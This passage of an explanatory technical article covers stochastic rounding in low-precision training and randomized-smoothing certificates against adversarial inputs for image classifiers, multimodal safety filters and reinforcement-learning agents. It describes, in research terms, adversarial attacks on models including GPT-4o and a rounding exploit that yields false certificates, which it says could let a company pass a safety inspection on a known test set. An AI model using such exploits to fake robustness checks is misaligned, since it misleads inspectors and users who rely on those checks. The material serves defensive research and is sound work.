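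A different control rule may reduce the oscillation without noise. In *Switched control for quantized feedback systems*, Papadopoulos, Terraneo and colleagues (2017) designed a controller that switches between modes to limit the effect of rounding in both measurement and action. In simulations, it did better than one designed without accounting for rounding. Random rounding can still be useful for other reasons. In *Quantum Encrypted Control of Networked Systems*, Ren, Quevedo and colleagues (2025) use it to send data over a link with few bits while hiding the encryption keys, and derive a trade-off between protection and rounding error.

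### Small updates lost in training

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, and developers often store these numbers in coarse formats to save memory and time. Between 1 and 2, the 16-bit format BF16 can only hold values about 0.0078 apart. Suppose a weight is 1 and every update adds 0.001. Rounding to the nearest value returns the weight to 1 each time, so after 500 updates it is still 1 instead of 1.5. *Clean* (2026), which stores part of the training state in 8 bits, calls such losses "a subtle but fatal failure mode".

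Stochastic rounding avoids the loss by rounding up or down at random, with a higher probability for the nearer value. Here the weight moves up one step with probability 0.001/0.0078, or about 13%. After 500 updates it averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. This is equivalent to adding uniform dither before rounding to the nearest value. According to *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025), Amazon's Trainium chips can do stochastic rounding this way, with less than 2% overhead on a 16-bit matrix multiplication.

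*Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (Ozkara, Yu and Park, 2025) compares stochastic rounding with mixed-precision training, which keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. In language models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, stochastic rounding gave better predictions of held-out text, used 30% less memory and ran up to 1.54 times as fast. It needed a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger. Earlier studies that kept the settings of mixed precision had found stochastic rounding slightly worse. When updates are tiny, a weight can go many steps before it is randomly rounded to a new value. In one toy problem, 32-bit training took 4,600 steps and stochastic rounding took 7,700 on average.

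In 4-bit formats, which have at most 16 values, the noise is much larger, and it matters where developers apply it. According to *Quartet II* (2026), all existing 4-bit training methods use stochastic rounding. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained stably when developers applied stochastic rounding to the gradients, from which training computes the updates, but diverged when they applied it to the weights or to the values passing between layers. The paper suggests that the extra rounding error caused the divergence. Gradient noise can average out over many updates, whereas noise in the weights changes the network's output immediately.

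Later recipes are just as selective. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses stochastic rounding only for gradients, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses it in only one of the two calculations that take gradients as input. Both warn that too few random bits can bring bias back. With two random bits, for example, the chance of rounding up can only be a multiple of 25%, so a value of 0.3Δ can't round to 0.3Δ on average. Removing bias also isn't always worth the added variance. *Four Over Six* (2025) compared three ways of rounding gradients, and the best was a biased one with less rounding error than the two unbiased ones.

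Losing updates to rounding doesn't always harm a model. Shang (2026, *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy*) continued training Pythia-410M, an already trained language model, with its weights rounded to 8 bits. Nearest rounding left about 99.7% of the weights unchanged at each update. After 256 updates, nearest rounding gave the lowest error on held-out text in all six comparisons, lower even than 32-bit weights, while stochastic rounding left the model worse than at the start. But when Shang had earlier trained models from scratch for 10,000 updates, stochastic rounding recovered about 90% of what nearest rounding lost relative to 32-bit weights.

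A plausible reason is that many late updates cancel out. Suppose a weight's updates alternate between +1% and −1% of a rounding step. Nearest rounding correctly leaves the weight unchanged. Stochastic rounding gives it a 1% chance of moving a whole step at each update, so after 256 updates its position has a standard deviation of 1.6 steps. When training from scratch, more of the updates push in a consistent direction, so nearest rounding loses useful progress.

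### When the average never forms

Dither helps only if something downstream averages the results before they do harm, and if the true value stays roughly constant during the averaging. The noise must also match the rounding step, Δ, in size and be independent of the signal. Vibration from a robot's own motors could fail both of these requirements, because it may fade as the robot slows down near a staircase. If the vibration shrinks to half a step, an input of 0.3Δ gives an average output of 0.1Δ.

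An irreversible decision based on a single reading doesn't benefit from averaging. Suppose the robot is 0.3 metres from the edge, its sensor rounds to whole metres, and it drives on unless the sensor reports 0. Without dither, the sensor reports 0 and the robot stops. With uniform dither, the sensor reports 1 metre on 30% of readings, and acting on one of those sends the robot over the edge. If the robot had averaged 20 readings first, the result would have been about 0.3 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtractive dither makes a single reading less erratic, but that reading can still be wrong by up to half a step, as with plain rounding.

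Even where averaging is possible, dither has alternatives that add no noise, the simplest being a finer rounding step. Making the step ten times smaller cuts the mean squared error by a factor of 100. Matching that with uniform dither that isn't subtracted after rounding requires averaging about 200 readings. In training, the 32-bit copy of the weights serves the same purpose but uses more memory.

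Dither can also be deterministic, stepping through evenly spaced offsets instead of drawing them at random. With ten offsets from −0.45Δ to +0.45Δ, a constant input of 0.3Δ gives Δ exactly three times in ten, so the average is exact after ten readings. With ten random offsets, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.14Δ. For other constant inputs, the deterministic average is never off by more than 0.05Δ. Unlike random dither, however, a fixed sequence can match a rhythm in the signal. If the robot's frame shakes in time with the offsets, each offset always coincides with the same part of the shake, and the average can be wrong however long the robot waits.

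Error feedback instead stores what each rounding discards and adds it to the next value. For a constant input of 0.3Δ, it also outputs Δ three times in ten, and the running total is never wrong by more than half a step. With random dither, the total after 100 readings has a standard deviation of 4.6 steps. Kahan summation, which Ozkara and colleagues list among the alternatives to stochastic rounding, is a version of error feedback used in training. It stores an extra number for every weight, so stochastic rounding has the advantage when memory is short.

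## What does a randomized-smoothing certificate guarantee?

An attacker can usually make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial input. Large commercial models share this weakness. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites two attacks from 2025 that got such models, including GPT-4o, to describe pictures as the attacker wished more than 90% of the time.

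Many defenses looked strong until someone tried a better attack, so some researchers prefer defenses that come with a proof, such as randomized smoothing. Like dither, it adds noise before an abrupt decision and averages afterwards. The average here is a vote over many noisy copies of one picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far an attacker must change the picture before the result of the vote can change. Earlier papers had proved only smaller distances for the same method.

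### From a vote to a radius

The method starts with an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often to noisy copies of the picture x:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and the values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. Cohen and colleagues measure a change to the picture by its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values. A change of size 1 could turn one value from 0 to 1, or alter 1,000 values by about 8 steps each.

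Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a large network, so the certification program estimates them:

1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common class, A, as its guess.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts how many receive A. The copies must be fresh because A may have won the first count by luck.
3. From this count it computes p_A, a lower bound on the true probability of A, by a method that sets the bound too high at most 0.1% of the time. It takes p_B = 1 − p_A as an upper bound for every other class.
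4. If p_A is above one half, it returns A and a radius. Otherwise it abstains.

The radius is

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, so R is about 1.16. No change smaller than that can alter g's answer.

The 0.99 in this example is the bound, not the observed share. If 99% of 100,000 copies receive A, the bound is 98.9% and the radius is 1.145. If 99% of only 1,000 copies receive A, the bound is 97.6% and the radius is 0.99.

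The number of copies also caps the radius. If the classifier answers A for all n copies, the lower bound on p_A is still only α^(1/n), where α is the permitted error rate of 0.001. The largest possible radius is therefore σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), even for a classifier that answers A to every picture.

| Noisy copies | Highest possible p_A | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
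| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

### Why the radius holds

When an attacker shifts the picture by δ, the noisy copies form a cloud around x + δ instead of x. The program has measured how often f answers A in the old cloud, but not where. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the worst case, the classifier that would answer A least often in the new cloud among all those that answer A with probability p_A in the old one.

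The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests, identifies this classifier. It answers A at the points that are most common in the old cloud relative to the new one, and it adds further points in that order until their probability in the old cloud reaches p_A. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, this order depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the attacker's shift. The worst classifier therefore divides the space with a flat wall at right angles to the shift. In the new cloud, its probability of answering A is

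Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the shift. With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 can reduce A's share from 99% to 91%, a shift of 1 can reduce it to 63%, and a shift of 1.16 can reduce it to 50%, where A may lose. Every other classifier with the same p_A keeps at least as large a share. And because the worst classifier could be the real one, nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

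The robot that brakes when its reading falls below 0.5 metres has this kind of flat boundary. Suppose its reading is 0.4 metres and the noise has σ = 0.1. The robot then brakes on 84% of noisy readings, which gives a radius of 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.84), or 0.1 metres. That is the distance from the reading to the limit, so smoothing makes the robot no harder to fool. Cohen and colleagues show the same for every linear classifier. Smoothing can help when the boundary between classes is ragged, with small pockets of wrong answers close to ordinary pictures. A directed attack can find such a pocket, but few noisy copies of the picture land in it, so it has little effect on the vote.

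### What the proof leaves out

The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, but the answer may still be wrong. If the classifier in the Tallinn delivery robot had read the red signal as green on nearly every noisy copy, the program would have certified the mistake. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and the program certifies to a given radius.

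The guarantee also ends at the radius, which can exclude changes that nobody would see. A standard colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening all of them by one step out of 255 is a change of size 1.52, well outside a radius of 1.16. Rotating the camera slightly usually causes a far larger change.

Some changes inside the radius call for a different answer. Suppose a distant pedestrian signal fills a single pixel. When it turns from red to green, the pixel's red value falls by 200 steps and its green value rises by 200, a change of size 1.11. A certificate with radius 1.16 guarantees the same answer for both pictures, although a robot at the kerb needs a different answer for each.

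An attacker inside the radius can still do some damage. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change just within the limit can nearly tie the two leading classes. The ideal vote still has the same winner, but a program that samples a limited number of copies will often abstain. If the robot stops whenever its classifier abstains, the attacker can stop the robot. The certificate also covers only one decision about one picture, whereas a robot's actions change what it sees next. An attacker may also be able to query the classifier many times.

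### The price in accuracy and time

The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 by 224 picture has a typical size of 194, compared with a radius of 1.16. A classifier trained on clean pictures copes badly with this, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Accuracy still falls as σ rises. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, measured certified accuracy for four noise levels on CIFAR-10:

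| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 87.8% | 77.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 83.6% | 74.6% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 70.8% | 61.8% | 50.2% | 33.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 51.2% | 44.8% | 38.0% | 27.8% | 11.2% |

The zeros come from the cap on the radius, which is 3.81σ for 100,000 copies. Otherwise, less noise gives better results at small radii.

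If σ is chosen separately for each picture, an attacker could change the picture so that the program picks a different σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if σ stays constant throughout the certified region. The method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certifies that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and their error rates add up. On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1, this improved certified accuracy by 15.6% to 20.0% in relative terms over earlier methods of varying σ. It requires about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

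Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A vote over 100 copies took only 0.15 seconds, but it gave no radius and abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures. A moving robot would probably have to rely on such short votes. Its designers could quote a certified accuracy from earlier tests, but that is an average over the test pictures and doesn't give the radius for the picture in front of the robot.

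Each certificate also has a small chance of being false. If that chance were the full 0.1% and errors were independent, a set of 500 certificates would include at least one false certificate 39% of the time. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) argues that even this rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security depends on the result, and that lowering it would take many more noisy copies. The claim about extra copies seems overstated. In the example where 99% of 100,000 copies receive A, reducing the permitted error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius by less than 1%. The thousands of runs needed per picture are a more serious drawback.

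Smoothing works poorly for some ways of measuring a change. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker with an L∞ budget can change every value by the full budget. In a picture with d values, the L2 size of that change is √d times that of changing one value by the same amount. An L2 radius of 1.16 protects a small CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, against changes of about 5 brightness steps to every value. For a 224 by 224 picture, the same radius protects against changes of less than one step.

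Other kinds of noise don't remove this barrier. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a broad class of noise, the largest certifiable L∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as it does for Gaussian noise. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that as the number of pixels grows, noise strong enough to keep the radius fixed eventually hides the content of the image. One way to get past the barrier, according to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), is to collect more information about the base classifier than its class probabilities. Enlarged images are also easier to certify than these results suggest. Cohen and colleagues observed that an image at higher resolution stays recognizable under more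 noise, presumably because neighbouring pixels share much of their information.

### When the computer breaks the proof

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that exploits this rounding. It takes a number, subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back, and returns 1 if the result equals the original number. With exact arithmetic it would always return 1. On a computer, it almost always returns 1 for noisy copies of 210/255, because those copies were themselves computed by adding noise to 210/255. For noisy copies of 0, it returns 1 only 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5, the standard program certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, but the majority vote is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

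Extending the trick to images produced a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though every one of those images had an adversarial input within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use this to pass a safety inspection on a known test set, much as carmakers in the diesel scandal programmed cars to detect emissions tests.

They avoid rounded addition by drawing each noisy pixel directly as a whole number, from probabilities computed to high precision. When the program reused the same noise for all pictures, certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. For ordinary classifiers, certified accuracy differed from the standard method by at most 0.4 percentage points. Rounding therefore probably invalidates few of their certificates, but the fix adds so little time that there is little reason not to use it. Certification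 methods without noise have similar problems. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes adversarial inputs inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and of a network checked by a well-known verification program.

The random-number generator is another weak point. Suppose the braking robot's program assumes noise of σ = 0.1 metres, but a faulty generator produces only half that much. The robot now brakes on 97.7% of noisy readings instead of 84%, and the formula gives a radius of 0.2 metres. The true distance to the limit is still 0.1 metres, so an attacker who adds 0.15 metres can change a decision that was certified. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) demonstrates deliberate attacks of this kind on randomized smoothing, one of which alters a single bit in every 64 inside the generator. It concludes that existing standards for random-number generators don't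 protect against these attacks.

### Certified accuracy since 2019, with and without noise

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Random guessing would get 0.1% right. Much of the later progress came from removing the noise before classification. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, cleans up each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The proof still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including the two networks combined.

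But the cleaned pictures differ from the originals, and the difference grows with σ. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for the noise that made the cleaned pictures most confusing to the classifier, then trained it on those pictures. This set new records for certified accuracy on ImageNet and two smaller collections. Later that year, Sun and colleagues reported that varying σ produced ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Strong noise remains difficult even with a diffusion model. In tests at σ between 1 and 2 in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), using five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean pictures.

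The main noise-free alternative limits how fast a network's output can change. Suppose a two-class network answers according to the sign of a score, and a change of size r in the picture moves the score by at most K·r. Then a change smaller than the score's absolute value divided by K cannot alter the answer. Smoothing creates a similar limit by averaging, since Φ⁻¹ of a class's average vote changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. LipNeXt has K = 1 by construction, because it uses only operations that never increase the distance between two pictures, such as rotations, shifts and absolute values. A single run then gives an exact radius, apart from rounding.

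LipNeXt, scaled up to 2 billion parameters, certified 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1. An earlier noise-free network certified 14.2%, and smoothing had reached 37% in 2019. At radius 0.14, a separately trained LipNeXt certified 41.2%. A smoothed classifier from 2019 certified 49% at radius 0.5, so it must have certified at least 49% at 0.14. Both smoothed classifiers were also more accurate on clean pictures, at 57% against LipNeXt's 41% in the first comparison and 67% against 57% in the second. On ImageNet, smoothing therefore has an advantage over this noise-free alternative, provided the user can accept the extra runs and a small error rate.

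### Certificates for text, and for text with pictures

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so smoothing for text needs another kind of randomness. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words at random and takes a vote over the predictions for the shortened texts. Two texts that differ by a few words often become identical after enough deletions, much as noisy versions of two similar pictures overlap. The certificate covers changes of up to a certain number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their words, so *AdaptDel* varies the deletion rate with length. This increased the median number of altered texts that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-word text, that corresponds to only about five more changed words, because each further substitution multiplies the number of possible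 texts by several million.

Some systems read text and pictures together, and an attacker may change both. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies safety filters for cases where a caption and a photograph are each innocent but harmful together. Separate certificates for text and pictures can't simply be combined. Suppose 90% of noisy copies look unsafe, and either attack alone could reduce this to 60%. Applying the two guarantees in turn ensures only that about 22% of copies still look unsafe after both attacks.

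Delattre and colleagues apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to word and picture changes together, which gives a single certificate for a set number of word changes and a set L2 change to the picture. They also let the filter flag an input when far fewer than half of its noisy copies look unsafe. At σ = 0.5, if 90% of copies look unsafe, lowering the required share from 50% to 10% doubles the certified L2 radius for the picture from 0.64 to 1.28. It probably also causes more false alarms on harmless inputs.

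For systems that write free text, Xia and colleagues certify a stage before the text is written. They smooth the network that turns an image into a vector, and prove a limit on how far an attack can change the vector's direction. This yields a certified answer if the system chooses its answer by comparing such directions. It doesn't guarantee that the wording a language model produces from the vector will stay the same.

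### Dither with an exact certificate

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, replaced added noise with a form of random rounding for this distance. They divide the brightness scale into intervals of width w, shift the dividing points by a random amount, and replace each pixel value with the middle of its interval. This is essentially subtractive dither, because shifting the dividing points has the same effect as adding an offset before rounding and subtracting it afterwards. The two differ only at the ends of the scale, where some intervals are shorter than w.

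The proof is simpler than the Gaussian one. If an attacker changes a pixel by 0.1, the rounded value stays the same unless a dividing point falls between the old value and the new one, which happens with probability 0.1/w. These probabilities add up across pixels, so an attack of L1 size r changes the rounded picture with probability at most r/w, and no class's share of the vote can change by more than that. If w = 4 and the winner has 80% of the vote to the runner-up's 10%, the radius is 1.4, because an attack of that size can move each share by at most 35 points, which would bring both to 45%. At this setting the intervals are four times as wide as the brightness scale, so three-quarters of the values have no dividing point on their scale and become a neutral 0.5.

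The sum of probabilities is valid even if the pixels' random shifts depend on one another. Levine and Feizi therefore give each pixel a fixed offset and add one shared shift to all of them. For images with pixel values in steps of 1/255, the shared shift has only 255·w possible values, or 1,020 when w = 4. The program tries them all and counts the votes exactly, so it needs no confidence bound, and sampling error can't produce a false certificate.

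This shortcut doesn't work with additive noise. Suppose a classifier outputs A when the first of two pixels is more than 0.4 brighter than the second. Adding the same noise to both pixels doesn't change the difference between them, so the classifier always outputs A for (0.8, 0.2) and never for (0.6, 0.4), although the two inputs are only 0.4 apart in L1 distance.

On CIFAR-10, the exact method certified 36% of pictures at L1 radius 4, compared with 27% for additive noise. At the highest noise level, it took 0.41 seconds per picture instead of 13.44. Levine and Feizi also tested their random rounding with independent shifts and sampled votes. At moderate noise levels, this did about as well as additive noise, and the exact method did better than both. The protection came from averaging over many shifts, and drawing the shifts at random only added sampling error. *Provable Adversarial Robustness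 for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) extends the exact method to distances that count many tiny changes as larger than one big change with the same total.

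## Does the guarantee hold for an agent that acts over many steps?

An attacker targeting an image classifier has to choose how to change the picture before the classifier draws its noise. But an agent acts many times in an episode, meaning one complete run of a task, and each action reveals something about the noise the agent has just drawn. The attacker can use this information to choose the next change.

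Suppose a robot crosses a narrow ramp with a drop on each side. It steers twice, veering right if its noisy sensor reading is positive and left if it is negative, and it falls if it veers the same way both times. The true reading is 0 each time, so without an attack the robot falls half the time. An attacker can change the two readings by a total L2 distance of σ. If the attacker must choose both changes in advance, the best plan is to add about 0.7σ to each reading, and the robot falls 64% of the time. An attacker who can watch the robot leaves the first reading alone, sees which way the robot veers, and shifts the second reading by σ in that direction. The robot then falls 84% of the time.

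*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses a similar two-step case to show why the one-shot proof fails. That proof compares two Gaussian distributions that differ only by a fixed shift. On the ramp, the attacker shifts half of the second readings one way and half the other, so the attacked readings no longer follow a Gaussian distribution.

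### One budget for a whole episode

Policy smoothing adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. The agent acts on each noisy observation without taking a vote over many noisy copies, so smoothing adds almost nothing to the running time. The attacker may base each change to an observation on all earlier observations, actions and noise. The only limit is that the square root of the sum of the squared sizes of all the changes cannot exceed a budget B.

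Take any outcome that an observer could judge as yes or no at the end of the episode, such as "the parcel arrived". If it has a probability of at least p without an attack, then under any attack within the budget its probability is

P ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This is the one-shot formula with the total budget in place of the size of a single change. Without an attack, the robot stays on the ramp 50% of the time. With B = σ, the formula guarantees that it stays on at least 16% of the time, which is exactly how often it does against the watching attacker.

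The proof is an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson argument. It turns any attack into a simpler one that is at least as strong in the worst case:

1. An attacker who acts partly at random does no better than one who always makes the most damaging of those random choices. An attacker also loses nothing by spending the whole budget. The proof therefore only needs to consider attackers who do both.
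2. Given everything that happened earlier, the last two changes amount to a shift of a fresh Gaussian cloud. The worst case is again a flat wall, and only the size of the shift matters, not its direction. A single change of the same total size is therefore just as damaging, so changes of 3 and 4 become one change of 5.
3. Repeating this merger backwards through the episode puts the whole budget into one number in the first observation. That is a one-shot attack, and the old formula applies.

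The merged attack is the strongest one only against the worst possible combination of agent and task, so a real attacker shouldn't necessarily use the whole budget at the start. Kumar and colleagues construct such a combination, a one-step game, to show that proving a better bound requires assumptions about the task.

### How length uses up the guarantee

Suppose the delivery robot completes 95% of its trips when noise is added to its observations and there is no attacker. An attacker then changes every observation by 0.1σ, so the total change after T steps, measured by the Euclidean norm, is 0.1σ·√T.

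| Steps | Total budget B | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1σ | 94% |
| 25 | 0.5σ | 87% |
| 100 | σ | 74% |
| 400 | 2σ | 36% |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 6% |

At ten readings a second, 400 steps take 40 seconds. Doubling the noise would restore the 74% guarantee, but only if the robot still completed 95% of its trips.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four simulated reinforcement learning tasks, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

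| Task | New observation at each step | Length in steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 numbers | up to 200 | 1 for each step the pole stays up |
| Pong, one round | 84 × 84 grey image | about 100 | 1 for a win |
| Freeway | 84 × 84 grey image | 250 | points in the game |
| Mountain Car | 2 numbers | up to 999 | 1 for reaching the goal |

They estimated p from 10,000 episodes per task. For one-round Pong this took roughly an hour, and it only has to be done once, before anyone uses the agent. For a reward with many possible values, they applied the formula to the chance of exceeding each value and added up the results. In Cartpole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average reward against any attack was higher than the average reward an undefended agent achieved under one attack, which used its budget only on the steps where a wrong action would reduce the reward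 most.

The undefended agent was a weak baseline, however. In the main Cartpole test it used the last five observations, although one is enough to solve the task. A version that used one observation was much harder to attack, probably because it had 4 inputs instead of 20. The smoothed agents also trained with noise and the undefended ones didn't, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of noise during training from the effect of noise during use.

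When Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents, the agents did far better than their certificates guaranteed. The researchers could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak. They had adapted an attack designed to change a smoothed classifier's average answer over many noisy copies of an input. A smoothed agent acts on a single noisy copy, so an attack that changes the average may still fail on that copy.

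The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has scored 21 goals, because the reward it guaranteed was too low to be useful. The formula allows for a worst case in which a single change affects all later rewards. But in Pong, little carries over from one round to the next, so an attacker needs about five times the budget to spoil 25 rounds as badly as one. To certify against that budget, the agent would need five times the noise, and a longer game doesn't make it able to tolerate that much.

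The number of test episodes also limits the guarantee, as the number of noisy copies does for a picture. Even if an agent succeeds in all 10,000 episodes, the guarantee drops below one half once B exceeds 3.4σ. At 0.1σ per step and ten steps a second, B reaches that level after about two minutes.

### Certifying single actions

Another approach is to prove that no attack can change what the agent does at each step. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) develops such certificates for agents that estimate the future reward of every available action and take the one with the highest estimate. The smoothed agent averages these estimates over many noisy copies of the observation. The averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, replace the vote shares in the one-shot formula. If σ = 0.1 and the two best actions have rescaled averages of 0.6 and 0.5, no change to the observation smaller than 0.013 can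 alter the choice.

If every change in an episode is smaller than the episode's smallest radius, all the actions stay the same. In a world without randomness, so does the total reward. But a single step with a tiny radius limits this guarantee to tiny changes, and such steps seem to be common. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) recorded the smallest gap between the values of the two best actions over 10,000 games of Cartpole, and it was zero for agents trained in the usual way with noise. When the pole is almost upright, pushing left may be about as good as pushing right. A changed action there probably does little harm, but a certificate for single actions can't take that into account.

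Wu and colleagues therefore added a search. For a given size of attack, it lists the actions that the attacker could force at each step, follows every resulting sequence, and returns the lowest total reward. That total is a lower bound for every episode from the given starting point, not just on average, and on some tasks it exactly matched the reward under a real attack. But the search works only if the environment has no randomness, and the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million sequences.

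They also bounded the total reward directly, in two ways. The first bound limits how fast the average reward can fall as the attack grows, but it is very loose. For the robot with a 95% success rate, it guarantees only 15% at B = σ, compared with 74% from policy smoothing. The second bound guarantees that the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the reward without an attack at B = σ, and at least the 2nd at B = 2σ. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) say in *ReCePS* that the certificates in *CROP* don't cover attackers who adapt during the episode.

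Wu and colleagues compared nine ways of training agents. On Freeway, more smoothing noise steadily improved the certificates of agents trained with a penalty for sensitivity to small input changes. More noise barely improved the certificates of agents with ordinary training, or even those trained with Gaussian noise. Much of the protection on this task therefore seems to depend on how stable training has already made the agent.

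### Better bounds and better training

Mu and colleagues returned to bounding the total reward, using a different optimization. From a similar number of episodes, they obtained higher guarantees than policy smoothing, especially on Freeway at large budgets. Kumar and colleagues' formula is already the best possible when the distribution of rewards is known, so the improvement probably comes from a difference in how the two methods allow for sampling error.

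That allowance can change the guarantee substantially. Suppose an agent succeeds in all 10,000 test episodes. A general allowance that covers every possible reward at once, which Kumar and colleagues used for some tasks, lowers p to 98.6%. An exact calculation for one outcome lowers it only to 99.97%, at 95% confidence. At B = 2σ, the general allowance gives a guarantee of 58%, and the exact calculation gives 92%.

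*ReCePS* also covers attackers who can change a limited number of the agent's actions. This certificate requires the agent to pick its worst action with a fixed probability, which is strange for a safety method.

Wang and colleagues improved the agent instead of the bound. Their training method, CAMP, rewards a wide gap between the values of the two best actions, while a second network keeps the estimates realistic. They then certified the agents with ordinary policy smoothing. In the five-observation version of Cartpole at σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the guaranteed reward for budgets between 0.2 and 1. The gains on Pong, Freeway and a third video game were smaller. Training took about twice as long on most tasks. For Freeway, it took 29.75 hours on a graphics processor instead of 14.60.

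Some of CAMP's benefit does not depend on noise. In a simulated driving task, an agent trained with CAMP but without noise withstood large attacks better than agents trained in the usual way. Noise still has a drawback, which Wang and colleagues note: the reward guaranteed for smoothed agents is considerably lower than the reward the same agents collect without noise.

Adding noise can lower performance enough that developers leave it out. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with σ = 0.10 reduced the success rate to about 65% when there was no attack. The researchers therefore deployed the agents without smoothing and used the certificate only to check that training had made them stable. The certificate's guarantee does not apply to the deployed agents, because its proof requires the noise.

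### From reward to accidents

A guaranteed average reward limits accidents only to the extent that accidents lower the reward. Suppose each of a robot's trips ends in either a delivery, which earns 10 points, or a fall, which loses 100. A guarantee of 5 points per trip on average allows the robot to fall on up to about 4.5% of trips. If falls didn't affect the reward at all, the guarantee would allow any number of them.

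Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, replace the average with a measure that penalizes bad episodes more heavily:

(1/β)·log E[exp(βX)]

Here X is the total reward and β is a negative number that sets the degree of caution. A robot that earns exactly 5 points on every trip scores 5. A robot that earns 10 points on most trips but falls on 4.5% of them, losing enough points to bring its average down to 5, scores about −40 when β = −0.05. Training agents to be cautious generally raised their certified scores, particularly against large attacks, but too much caution lowered them again. This measure suits safety better than an average does, though an operator still can't use it to determine how often the robot might fall.

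Policy smoothing can directly bound the probability that a robot falls, because its theorem applies to any yes-or-no outcome. If the robot falls with probability at most p without an attack, it falls with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ) under attack.

| Chance of a fall without an attack | Highest chance at B = σ | Highest chance at B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 14% |
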